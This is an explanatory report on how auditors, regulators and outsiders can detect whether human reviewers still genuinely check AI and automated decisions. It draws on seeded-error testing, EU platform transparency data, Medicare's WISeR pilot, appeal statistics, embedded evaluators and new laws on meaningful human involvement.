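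In the hospital's data, the share of slides that a reader calls abnormal is an easier indicator to collect, and is roughly comparable to an override rate. It tracked the catch rate closely when the laboratory was catching 85% (a correlation of 0.83), but at 88% the correlation fell to 0.28. Such an indicator may identify poor reviewers in a weak team but be of little use in a good one.

*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that the programme's laboratories rechecked every negative slide for about 60 seconds, because studies had found this as good at preventing missed cases as a full review of 10% of them. At least two laboratories mixed in known positive slides to test the second readers. An organisation that relies on second reviews of AI outputs could test its reviewers in the same way, by adding outputs with known errors.

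#### Higher limits for machine-assisted readers

The limit of 100 slides predates automated screening. In 2003 US regulators approved the first imaging system that helps readers find suspicious cells, and set its limit at 200 slides a day, including time spent on manual review. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that a second system, approved five years later, received a limit of 170. The reasoning was that a reader who examines only the areas a machine selects has less to look at on each slide.

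Reading 100 slides in eight hours allows 4.8 minutes per slide, and reading 200 allows 2.4. Gill (2012) argued in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to federal advisers, that almost any lower limits would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone would not be enough. New York has a lower limit for unassisted reading. The Wadsworth Center's latest proposed standards (2026) include a limit of 80 cervical slides a day, or six minutes each.

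A company that speeds up human review with AI could make the same argument for a higher quota. It should first test whether reviewers still catch errors in the parts of a case that the software did not highlight.

### Why the sample must include agreements

Many organisations send a case to a second reviewer only when the first reviewer disagrees with the AI, so the second reviewer never sees the errors the first one missed. The table shows 10,000 reviewed outputs, of which 200 are wrong.

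| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overruled the AI | 140 | 100 |
| Reviewer agreed with the AI | 60 | 9,700 |

Second reviewers who see only the top row will find 100 mistaken objections and no missed errors. Management might well conclude that reviewers object too often, and discourage objections. If the organisation also draws 500 cases at random from the bottom row, and the second reviewers recognise every error, they will find about three missed errors. That implies roughly 59 missed errors in all and a catch rate of about 70%.

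An estimate based on three errors is very imprecise, and second reviewers miss errors too. At three minutes a case, 500 second reviews take 25 hours. Reviewing thirty seeded errors takes an hour and a half and measures the catch rate more precisely. Second reviews are still worth doing because they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The second reviewers should receive agreements and disagreements mixed together, or they will know what answer to expect.

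### Objections and replies

Reviewers may recognise the tests, as airport screeners sometimes do. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. Of these images, 34% looked artificial in some respect or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

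The effect on scores was small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search the same images for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Using a statistical model of the results, they estimated that without badly aligned items the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. They recommend projecting threats into moderately cluttered bags, where the threats blend in better. In an AI pipeline, a customer with no history or an account number from an unusual range might give away a test case. Ghanem advises organisations to keep their test cases secret and rotate them. Organisations could also ask reviewers afterwards to guess which cases were tests.

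Colleagues can give a test away too. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had local staff run covert tests of airport screeners, then hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reports in *Aviation Security* (2016) that screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise.

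Planting errors could harm patients if a hospital altered a live record or delayed a diagnosis. To avoid this, hospitals can plant errors in copies of closed cases, with an automatic block on release, or test staff away from patients altogether. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, used realistic invented cases and recommends them for testing how clinicians work with AI before real use. However, its cases were written descriptions rather than scans, and people who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual.

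Thirty seeded-error tests take up about 1% of the 150 hours a full-time reviewer works each month, though someone must also build and maintain the cases. Second reviews take more staff time, and short-staffed organisations tend to drop them. In Swaziland, now Eswatini, the national laboratory tried to rescreen 10% of negative smears or briefly recheck all of them, but *The status of cervical cytology in Swaziland, Southern Africa* notes that severe staff shortages often made this impossible. An organisation that can't fully staff both should probably start with seeded errors and keep a small random sample for second review.

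Experts disagree about what counts as an error. *Tampered ML* (2026), a benchmark of flawed machine-learning experiments, dealt with this by showing experts an original design and an altered one without saying which was which. The experts chose the design they thought sounder, then learned what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid. Discarding the ambiguous cases makes scoring fairer but makes the test easier than real work. An organisation could keep those cases and report them separately.

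Whoever controls a test can cancel it, as U.S. Bank did when its tests kept finding suspicious activity that investigators never saw. A test can also lapse without such a motive. When American airports installed new X-ray machines between 2009 and 2012, TSA switched off threat projection on some of them for long periods because of software problems. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection results at all, and GAO found that TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported.

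Owners can also withhold evidence. Polish researchers identified 613 smears that might have been misread before women developed cervical cancer. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* states that laboratories refused or were unable to supply some of these slides. Three experts received only 431, which they reread blind, mixed with other slides.

QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains that the company, rather than the airports, creates and manages the images for Britain's regulated programme. An organisation could similarly have an outsider hold the test cases and receive the results directly. The outsider should treat a month without results as a failed test, because otherwise the organisation could easily avoid a bad score by stopping the tests.

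## Public reporting, appeals and outside examiners

Planting errors in an organisation's queue usually requires its cooperation, which customers, researchers and journalists rarely get. They have to rely on what the organisation publishes, the appeals of people it has turned down, and the findings of any examiner it has let in.

### What platforms report in Europe

The largest public record of whether people or software make decisions comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. When a platform removes or restricts a user's post, it must send a statement of reasons to a public database, which the European Commission launched in September 2023. One field records whether software detected the post, and another whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Platforms also publish transparency reports with totals for each period. Platforms with more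 than 45 million users in the EU must include the number of moderators for each language and the error rates of their automated systems.

Platforms' transparency reports and the database should describe the same decisions, so researchers can check one against the other. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) collected the contradictions that earlier studies had found. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X reported some automation in its transparency reports and none in the database.

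Since July 2025 platforms have had to use common templates for their reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports to use them, which cover the second half of 2025, with 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram still labelled no decision as fully automated. The extremes were TikTok, which labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated, and X, which labelled nearly all of its decisions as made without automation. X also recorded nearly all of its decisions as made on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible for human moderators.

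X's labels also cover very little of its moderation. X sent about 220,000 statements, all about reports of illegal content, while its transparency report listed almost 21 million actions it took on its own initiative under its own rules. The table compares the two sources for these own-initiative actions.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
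| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |

A mismatch does not show which figure is wrong, or that anyone meant to mislead. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that separate teams may compile the two sources, or that platforms may interpret the rules differently. The comparison also cannot reveal actions that a platform left out of both sources.

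The error rates are just as hard to use. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% for its automated moderation but a recall of 52%, which means the software found about half of the posts it should have. Both figures can be true after rounding, because if fewer than 1% of posts break the rules, software that misses half of them is still right more than 99% of the time. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so wide that the two figures probably measure different things. The law requires a separate figure for each official EU language, because software that works well in English may fail in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24.

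### What a consistent time series would need

Showing a decline in human review takes more than one report, however accurate each one is. The reports must define their figures the same way in every period and include the decisions from which people might have withdrawn.

| What the series needs | What platforms now supply |
|---|---|
| A fixed meaning for "automated" | Three labels, which platforms interpret differently |
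| Decisions to leave a post up as well as to remove it | A database of restrictions only |
| The hours that people spend reviewing | The number of moderators, by language |
| Error rates for people and for software | Error rates for software |
| Prompt records without gaps | Delays of several weeks on some platforms |

The first gap is the most serious, because a label cannot record a change if the platform never uses it. If Meta continues to label no decisions as fully automated, the database will not show its reported handover of human review requests to language models. Even correct labels would show only whether a person was involved in a decision, not how closely they reviewed it. A decision can count as partly automated whether a moderator studied the flagged post for two minutes or approved it in a batch of 50.

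Reported moderator numbers can also stay the same while review shrinks. A moderator who works in two languages may appear twice in the figures, and X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Meta uses some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers for content from outside the EU. It could move more of their time to Latin American content without changing the figure it reports for Europe.

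The new templates do let an outsider estimate moderators' workload by dividing the number of actions that were not fully automated by the number of moderators. If 1,000 moderators took 10 million such actions in half a year, or about 125 working days, each took 80 a day. That leaves about five minutes for each action in a seven-hour day. The real workload is higher, because moderators also look at posts they leave up. If the platform then halves the team and reports as many actions as before, either the remaining moderators have half as long for each action or some of the actions no longer involve them. This is the same kind of evidence as Cigna's monthly spreadsheets, but anyone could obtain it.

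Late records can make moderation appear to decline when it hasn't. In the second half of 2025, TikTok took a median of 17.6 days to send a statement to the database, and X took 30.9 days. X sent almost nothing in the first 56 days. A chart of July's decisions drawn in early August would have made it look as if X had almost stopped moderating.

A real change in the mix of cases can also look like a sudden withdrawal of human review. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) plots 1.58 billion statements by day around the 2024 European elections. The number of YouTube decisions jumped on 21 July 2024, and all the additional decisions were automatic. Most of them concerned advertisements for "other restricted businesses", so the mix of cases had changed, though the statements did not specify the kind of business. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a fuller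 version of the study, concludes that problems researchers had found soon after the database opened remained about a year later.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of full and partial automation, and automatic checks on each report before publication. With those changes, the new templates could start a consistent data series, but comparisons with data from before July 2025 would remain unreliable. Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose comparing the database with the platforms' internal data, which the DSA lets regulators and approved researchers request. This could uncover decisions that a platform never reported. Researchers would also need the platform's review logs to learn whether a person had examined a post.

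### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Much less is public about an American programme in which human review is the main safeguard. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to get approval first. On 1 January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For 13 types of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, doctors in those states can either ask for approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays.

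Six technology companies, one for each state, use AI to help screen the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, promises that software alone will not deny a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every denial to confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria.

The companies earn a share of the spending their denials avert. The share can be as much as 20%, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed to obtain records about the pilot. At that rate, and ignoring other adjustments, denying a $5,000 treatment earns a company $1,000. A poor score for accuracy and timeliness reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, so the company would still receive at least $900.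 CMS withholds the whole payment if the denial is later overturned, which gives companies a stronger reason to be careful, but only to the extent that doctors and patients contest wrong denials.

#### What is public about the clinicians

CMS has published what the clinicians must decide but little about how they work. Its payment document sets no minimum time for a review. CMS told companies applying to join that it would track measures such as the number of requests, processing times, resubmissions and appeal results. Those examples do not include the time a clinician spends on a case or how often clinicians reject a denial the software proposed.

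CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician's review before a denial but not before an approval. A company can also dismiss a request without anyone reviewing whether the patient needs the treatment, for instance because the patient's Medicare number is missing or the request is a duplicate. If a company automatically approved or dismissed a growing share of requests, its clinicians would see fewer cases while still reviewing every denial. CMS pays companies for denials but not for dismissals, so they have no direct financial reason to dismiss more requests. An outsider would still need monthly counts of approvals, denials and dismissals to rule out a shift toward automatic decisions.

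The clinicians' total hours would also show whether they had time for careful review. Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take about 3,300 hours, which is three months' work for seven full-time clinicians. At one minute each, a single full-time clinician could do them all in less than three months.

#### What the lawsuit revealed

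EFF asked CMS in January for its contracts with the companies, tests of their software and any audits. EFF sued on 25 March, after CMS missed the legal deadline to answer, and has since published two large sets of records.

Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, presented the first set of records, about 1,000 pages, on 8 September. It included denial figures, which showed that one of the two companies, Virtix, had denied more requests than it approved. Another company, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. EFF reports that Innovaccer intended to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Patients would have benefited, at least in the short term, but no clinician would have needed to look at those requests. CMS's statement about denials would still have been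 true, because there would have been no denials.

Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the second release, of more than 800 pages, on 27 October. It included letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes from them:

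| Company and state | CMS's complaint |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three |
| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters at all |
| Virtix, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and "denial patterns" raised questions about whether the company was following CMS's guidance |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline |

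Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The release contained no written replies from the other two.

The letters are evidence that CMS was supervising the companies and had found serious faults within weeks, but most of those faults concern delay. Only the complaint about Virtix's denial patterns bears on whether clinicians were making sound decisions, and it is a question rather than a finding. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), EFF was still asking after the second release whether the clinicians had enough time and authority to override the software.

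Patients can see even less. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a man named Magnuson, whose doctors requested a steroid injection three times and were denied each time. After the third denial, he learned that AI, not a person, had made the decision. If that is accurate, the company broke CMS's central rule. But a clinician may have signed each denial without Magnuson knowing. A denial letter that named the clinician and stated how long the review took would have shown which was true.

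### Appeals as a signal

If reviewers stop catching wrong decisions, more people should appeal successfully. Outsiders can therefore watch the overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, but it is hard to interpret. The best-known figures about WISeR are an example of this difficulty.

EFF's complaint, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials in Texas said 62% of requests received approval initially and 84% did once a human had reviewed them. There are at least two ways to read this:

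- **The clinicians were working well.** The software approved 62 of every 100 requests and proposed to deny 38. Clinicians then rejected 22 of those proposed denials, or 58%, before anyone received a letter.
- **The clinicians were approving denials too readily.** They signed all 38, and the 22 approvals came later, after doctors complained or sent more documents.

*WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, appears to treat the 84% as a share of denied requests only, which would bring total approvals to about 94%. To tell these readings apart, outsiders would need to know at what stage the human review happened and whether the clinician had new evidence. A denial that was reasonable given an incomplete file can be overturned even if no one was careless.

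#### The people who do not appeal

Few people appeal, and those who do are unusual. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to contest its bulk denials. Under WISeR, a doctor can resubmit a denied request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with one of the reviewing company's clinicians. But according to CMS's guide, Medicare's formal appeals are available only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay. A patient who gives up on the treatment never appears in the appeal statistics, even if the denial was wrong.

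Suppose that a company issues 10,000 denials, that people appeal 500 of them, and that 250 appeals succeed. The overturn rate is 50%, but the share of all denials that were wrong depends on who appealed:

share of denials that were wrong = *o* ÷ [*o* + *k* × (1 − *o*)]

Here *o* is the overturn rate, and *k* is how many times more likely people are to appeal a wrong denial than a correct one. If *k* is 1, half of the denials were wrong. If *k* is 4, 20% were wrong, and if *k* is 10, 9% were. Nobody outside the company can measure *k* without reviewing a random sample of the denials that people accepted.

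A change in the overturn rate is more informative than its level if the people who appeal stay much the same. In the next example, software proposes 10,000 denials, of which 2,000 are wrong. People appeal 12.5% of the wrong denials they receive and about 3% of the correct ones. Careful reviewers stop 70% of the wrong denials before they go out.

| Situation | Wrong denials issued | Appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
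|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, careful appeals | 600 | 325 | 75 | 23% |
| Rubber-stamping, careful appeals | 2,000 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Rubber-stamping, careless appeals | 2,000 | 500 | 75 | 15% |

When reviewers begin to rubber-stamp, the overturn rate more than doubles. In the last row, the people who decide appeals have become careless too and recognise only 30% of the wrong denials. The overturn rate is then lower than at the start, although the company issues more than three times as many wrong denials. A company that hears its own appeals could report this as an improvement. The overturn rate is trustworthy only if someone independent decides the appeals, or at least rechecks a sample of the failed ones.

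As at YouTube, appeals also don't reveal errors in people's favour, such as any unnecessary operations that Innovaccer's automatic approvals would have let through. Appeal results also arrive late, because the treatment, the refusal and the appeal each take time. Organisations should therefore publish appeals by the month of the original decision, and separate those that succeeded on new evidence from those that succeeded on the same file.

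Some of this information is beginning to appear. The DSA's new templates include the outcomes of users' complaints, with a separate category for appeals that never led to a decision, such as those users withdrew. In June, members of Congress asked CMS how many WISeR denials were overturned after doctors spoke to a company's clinicians, Healthcare Dive reports. They also asked when CMS would release its audits of the companies.

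### Examiners with access

An examiner inside the organisation can ask for the review log, which the public never sees. These arrangements differ in how much the examiner may inspect and whether anyone else learns the result.

| Examiner | Access | Publication | Is human review in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly auditor under the DSA | Relevant data and premises | The platform publishes the report and may remove confidential parts | Yes, where the DSA requires it, as in appeals |
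| CMS, auditing WISeR companies | The companies' decisions and reported data | Lawmakers were still asking for a release date in June 2026 | Mainly whether decisions meet Medicare's criteria |
| Resident bank examiner | The bank's books and records, by law | Findings normally stay confidential | Yes, as one of the bank's controls |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR reports independently, and Anthropic may require narrow redactions | Their access could allow it |
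| Four outside assessors at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, and OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays | Only if the agreed scope includes it |

#### Periodic audits

An audit of decisions can miss a collapse in review if the software is fairly accurate. Suppose software proposes 10,000 denials and 500 are wrong. If clinicians sign everything, 95% of the denials issued will be correct. If they stop 70% of the wrong ones, that rises to 98.4%. In a sample of 100, an auditor would expect five errors in the first case and one or two in the second, and chance could easily hide the difference. CMS describes its audits as checks that decisions match Medicare's coverage criteria. Such audits could give a good score to a company whose clinicians read nothing, unless the auditors also looked at review times or planted errors.

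Companies often pay for their own audits, as large platforms do under the DSA, and they know roughly when the audits will happen. A company could add reviewers for the months that the auditor samples. This is harder if the auditor chooses the months afterwards and takes the data from a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

#### Resident examiners

The OCC, U.S. Bank's main regulator, stations examiners at the largest American banks all year. They can track a threshold from quarter to quarter, monitor changes in staffing, and talk to the reviewers. They have far stronger legal powers than an auditor the bank has hired.

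An examiner who is present and has power can still miss a problem if they don't know what to ask. U.S. Bank hid the reason for its alert caps until an examiner who had once worked there began asking about them. Another weakness is that bank examiners' findings are confidential. Customers learn of them only when a case ends in public penalties, so they cannot use them to choose a bank that reviews its alerts properly.

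#### Evaluators embedded at AI companies

Anthropic used the comparison with bank examiners in October 2026, when it announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Unlike resident bank examiners, these evaluators have the right to publish. But their access depends on an agreement with the company, while a bank cannot lawfully turn its examiner away.

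Employee-level access could help an evaluator find out how much of a laboratory's AI-written code a person reads before the company uses it, which public data don't show. Each quarter, the evaluator could draw a random sample of changes and look up who reviewed each one and for how long. At OpenAI, this would have to fall within an assessor's agreed scope. An evaluator who studies only how a model behaves might not learn whether the laboratory's engineers still read the changes they approve.

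These arrangements also place examiners with the companies that build models, but much of the human review people rely on takes place elsewhere. An evaluator at Anthropic can't see whether a hospital or insurer that uses Claude is cutting the team that checks Claude's answers.

#### The auditor commitments of late 2026

Reuters reported in December 2026, citing the White House, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

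How well these audits detect a quiet withdrawal will depend on how those standards define a control. If a company only has to show that it has a policy on human oversight, an auditor only needs to confirm that the policy exists. If the company has to show coverage and catch rates over time, the auditor will have to examine the logs. At Meta, an auditor could ask for the dates and methods of the tests behind its switch to AI moderation. But the commitment concerns internal controls at AI companies, and content moderation might not count as an internal control.

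## Legal duties to prove that a person really decided

Outside examiners can study a company's reviewers only if the company or a law lets them in. Some laws instead attach different duties to a decision depending on whether a person or software made it. If software did, the organisation may have to notify the people affected, offer them an appeal or stop the practice. This gives organisations a reason to put a human signature on the software's decisions, and courts and regulators have had to decide when to disregard it.

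### Europe's test for a real decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is exempt if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Even then, the person can usually insist that a human intervene.

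Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click a button. A reviewer counts only if they consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely applies the software's results does not count. The authorities also want organisations to record the degree of human involvement when they assess a system's privacy risks. But organisations usually make this assessment before launch, so it describes the review they planned.

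The quiet withdrawal of human review can change the legal status of a decision. If a lender's staff gradually stop examining applications, its decisions become solely automated, and may become unlawful, without any change to its software or written policy.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the lender formally makes the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. Without this ruling, applicants could be left unprotected, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the agency would claim to have decided nothing.

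The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan. An investigator can check how often this happens from a lender's records, without knowing how much thought the loan officers gave each application. However, the EU court did not specify how often a lender must follow scores to count as drawing strongly on them.

#### Uber's deactivated drivers

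Uber has faced both a dispute over the quality of its human review and a penalty for having none. The dispute was with drivers whose accounts it had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that specialist employees had reviewed the cases, and a Dutch court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic or explained what qualifications they had. In effect, a company that relies on human review in its defence has to prove that the review was real.

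In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, the authority found that Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated others for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in these decisions.

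The authority found no human involvement at all, so its decision gives little guidance on how much would have been enough. The fine also came late, six years after a French human rights group's 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and about four years after the practice ended. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022.

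When a system is usually right, the audit trail of a careful reviewer may look much the same as that of one who approves whatever the system proposes, unless the trail also records time, evidence and known errors. Hennis, who works for a training company, is therefore too optimistic in expecting a regulator to recognise the second kind of reviewer immediately from the trail.

### Britain's rules since February 2026

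The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten this part. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions by software alone, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

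These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh the recommendation against other information and be able to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

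The British rules weaken the motive for faking human review, since an organisation can often automate openly. But they work poorly when an organisation does not realise that its reviewers have stopped reading. It will believe that people are still deciding, so it will not send the notices that Article 22C requires, and the people affected will have no particular reason to ask for a human.

### Colorado's presumption

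Colorado has tried to define what counts as evidence of a real decision. Its new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law covers decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care when software "materially influences" them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

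The attorney general's rules, adopted in November, shift the burden of proof to an employer that claims a score made no difference to a manager's choice. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a commentary for recruiters. If software ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the organisation using it looks at the output before or while deciding, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision. The organisation, called the deployer, can rebut this presumption with evidence about the person who decided.

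In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the reviews and interviews. A manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate cannot rebut it. The table lists the kinds of evidence that count and how each could mislead.

| Evidence about the decision-maker | How it could mislead |
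|---|---|
| Analysed substantial information besides the AI output | Someone can open a file without reading it |
| Had the time reasonably necessary | Time on the rota may go to other work |
| Had authority to carry out an independent review | Managers may discourage people from using it |
| Had expertise in the subject | Experts can be inattentive too |
| Sometimes decided against the output | Staff can reject a few outputs to create the evidence |

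A good review log would contain much of this evidence, but it may concern the wrong people. Suppose software ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter spends six minutes reading each of the top 20 applications, two hours in total. The employer can prove that a person carefully assessed those 20. But the applicants with a reason to complain are the other 380, who lost their chance because of their rank.

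#### Is agreement evidence of influence?

Business groups objected to an October draft that made a match between the output and the final decision one condition for the presumption. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this condition confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw feared that companies would then see little reason to conduct human review.

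The objection is sound for a single decision. Suppose that a tool and an independent reviewer each choose correctly between two options 95% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. They will agree in about 90% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²), so a single agreement proves almost nothing. The chance that they agree ten times in a row is still 37%, but for 100 times in a row it is only about one in 20,000. Agreement in 100 consecutive cases would therefore be strong evidence that the reviewer was following the tool, or that the two were making the same mistakes.

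A regulator who wants to distinguish independent judgment from rubber-stamping needs a reviewer's record over many decisions, because a deployer defending one decision can pick its best evidence for that case. Under the rules, decisions where the reviewer disagreed with the tool count as evidence, which should encourage deployers to keep longer records.

Consumer groups had the opposite complaint. EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. In August the attorney general's office had proposed two standards for rebutting the presumption. It chose the second, which is easier for companies to meet according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. Crenshaw welcomed that choice.

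#### Deployers that do not rebut

A deployer has to prove that a person really decided only if it uses that claim to avoid the law's duties. If it accepts that the law covers its software, it must notify people of the software's role, explain any adverse outcome within 30 days and answer requests for more information within 15 days. It can comply with these duties even if its staff approve every output without reading it, as long as its explanations are accurate.

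People who receive an adverse decision can ask for a human review, which the deployer must complete within 45 days without help from AI. The deployer can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules set out when a deployer may refuse and also cover debt collection.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed that deployers record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, the result and a written justification. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose comment appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, also asked for records of what reviewers had actually considered.

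The draft's record-keeping duty applied only to these requested reviews. If a company turns down 10,000 people and 2% ask for a review, it would have good records of 200 cases and perhaps none of the other 9,800. It could also satisfy some requests with a narrow check. In one of the draft's examples, after a shop's credit card system rejects a customer, the reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's score was below the threshold, but doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence. Such a review could catch a malfunction but would miss a badly chosen threshold.

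Nobody will test these rules in court soon. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney adds that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### California's two tests

Two sets of rules in California also depend on what the human does. The first is a set of privacy regulations that take effect on the same day as Colorado's law and apply to software that makes significant decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Littler, an employment law firm, tells employers that the regulations won't cover their software if they meet this test, but notes that this may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants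 for a few jobs.

The other is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on it primarily, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work product or witness interviews. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), drawing on law firms' summaries, explains that an employer may not use an output the reviewer cannot corroborate. Afterwards, the worker receives a notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result.

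The employer first decides for itself whether it relied "primarily" on the software. If it decides it didn't, it sends no notice, and the worker may never learn that software was involved. Corroboration is also a weaker check than a fresh decision, because a reviewer who looks for supporting facts will often find some. If a tracking system flags a warehouse worker as slow, for example, the reviewer may count earlier warnings in the personnel file as support, even though the same system generated them.

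Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore shows how little can separate automatic dismissal from human oversight. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". After The Verge published the letter in 2019, Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and said supervisors could override the process. A record of how often supervisors had overridden it would have been more informative than either statement.

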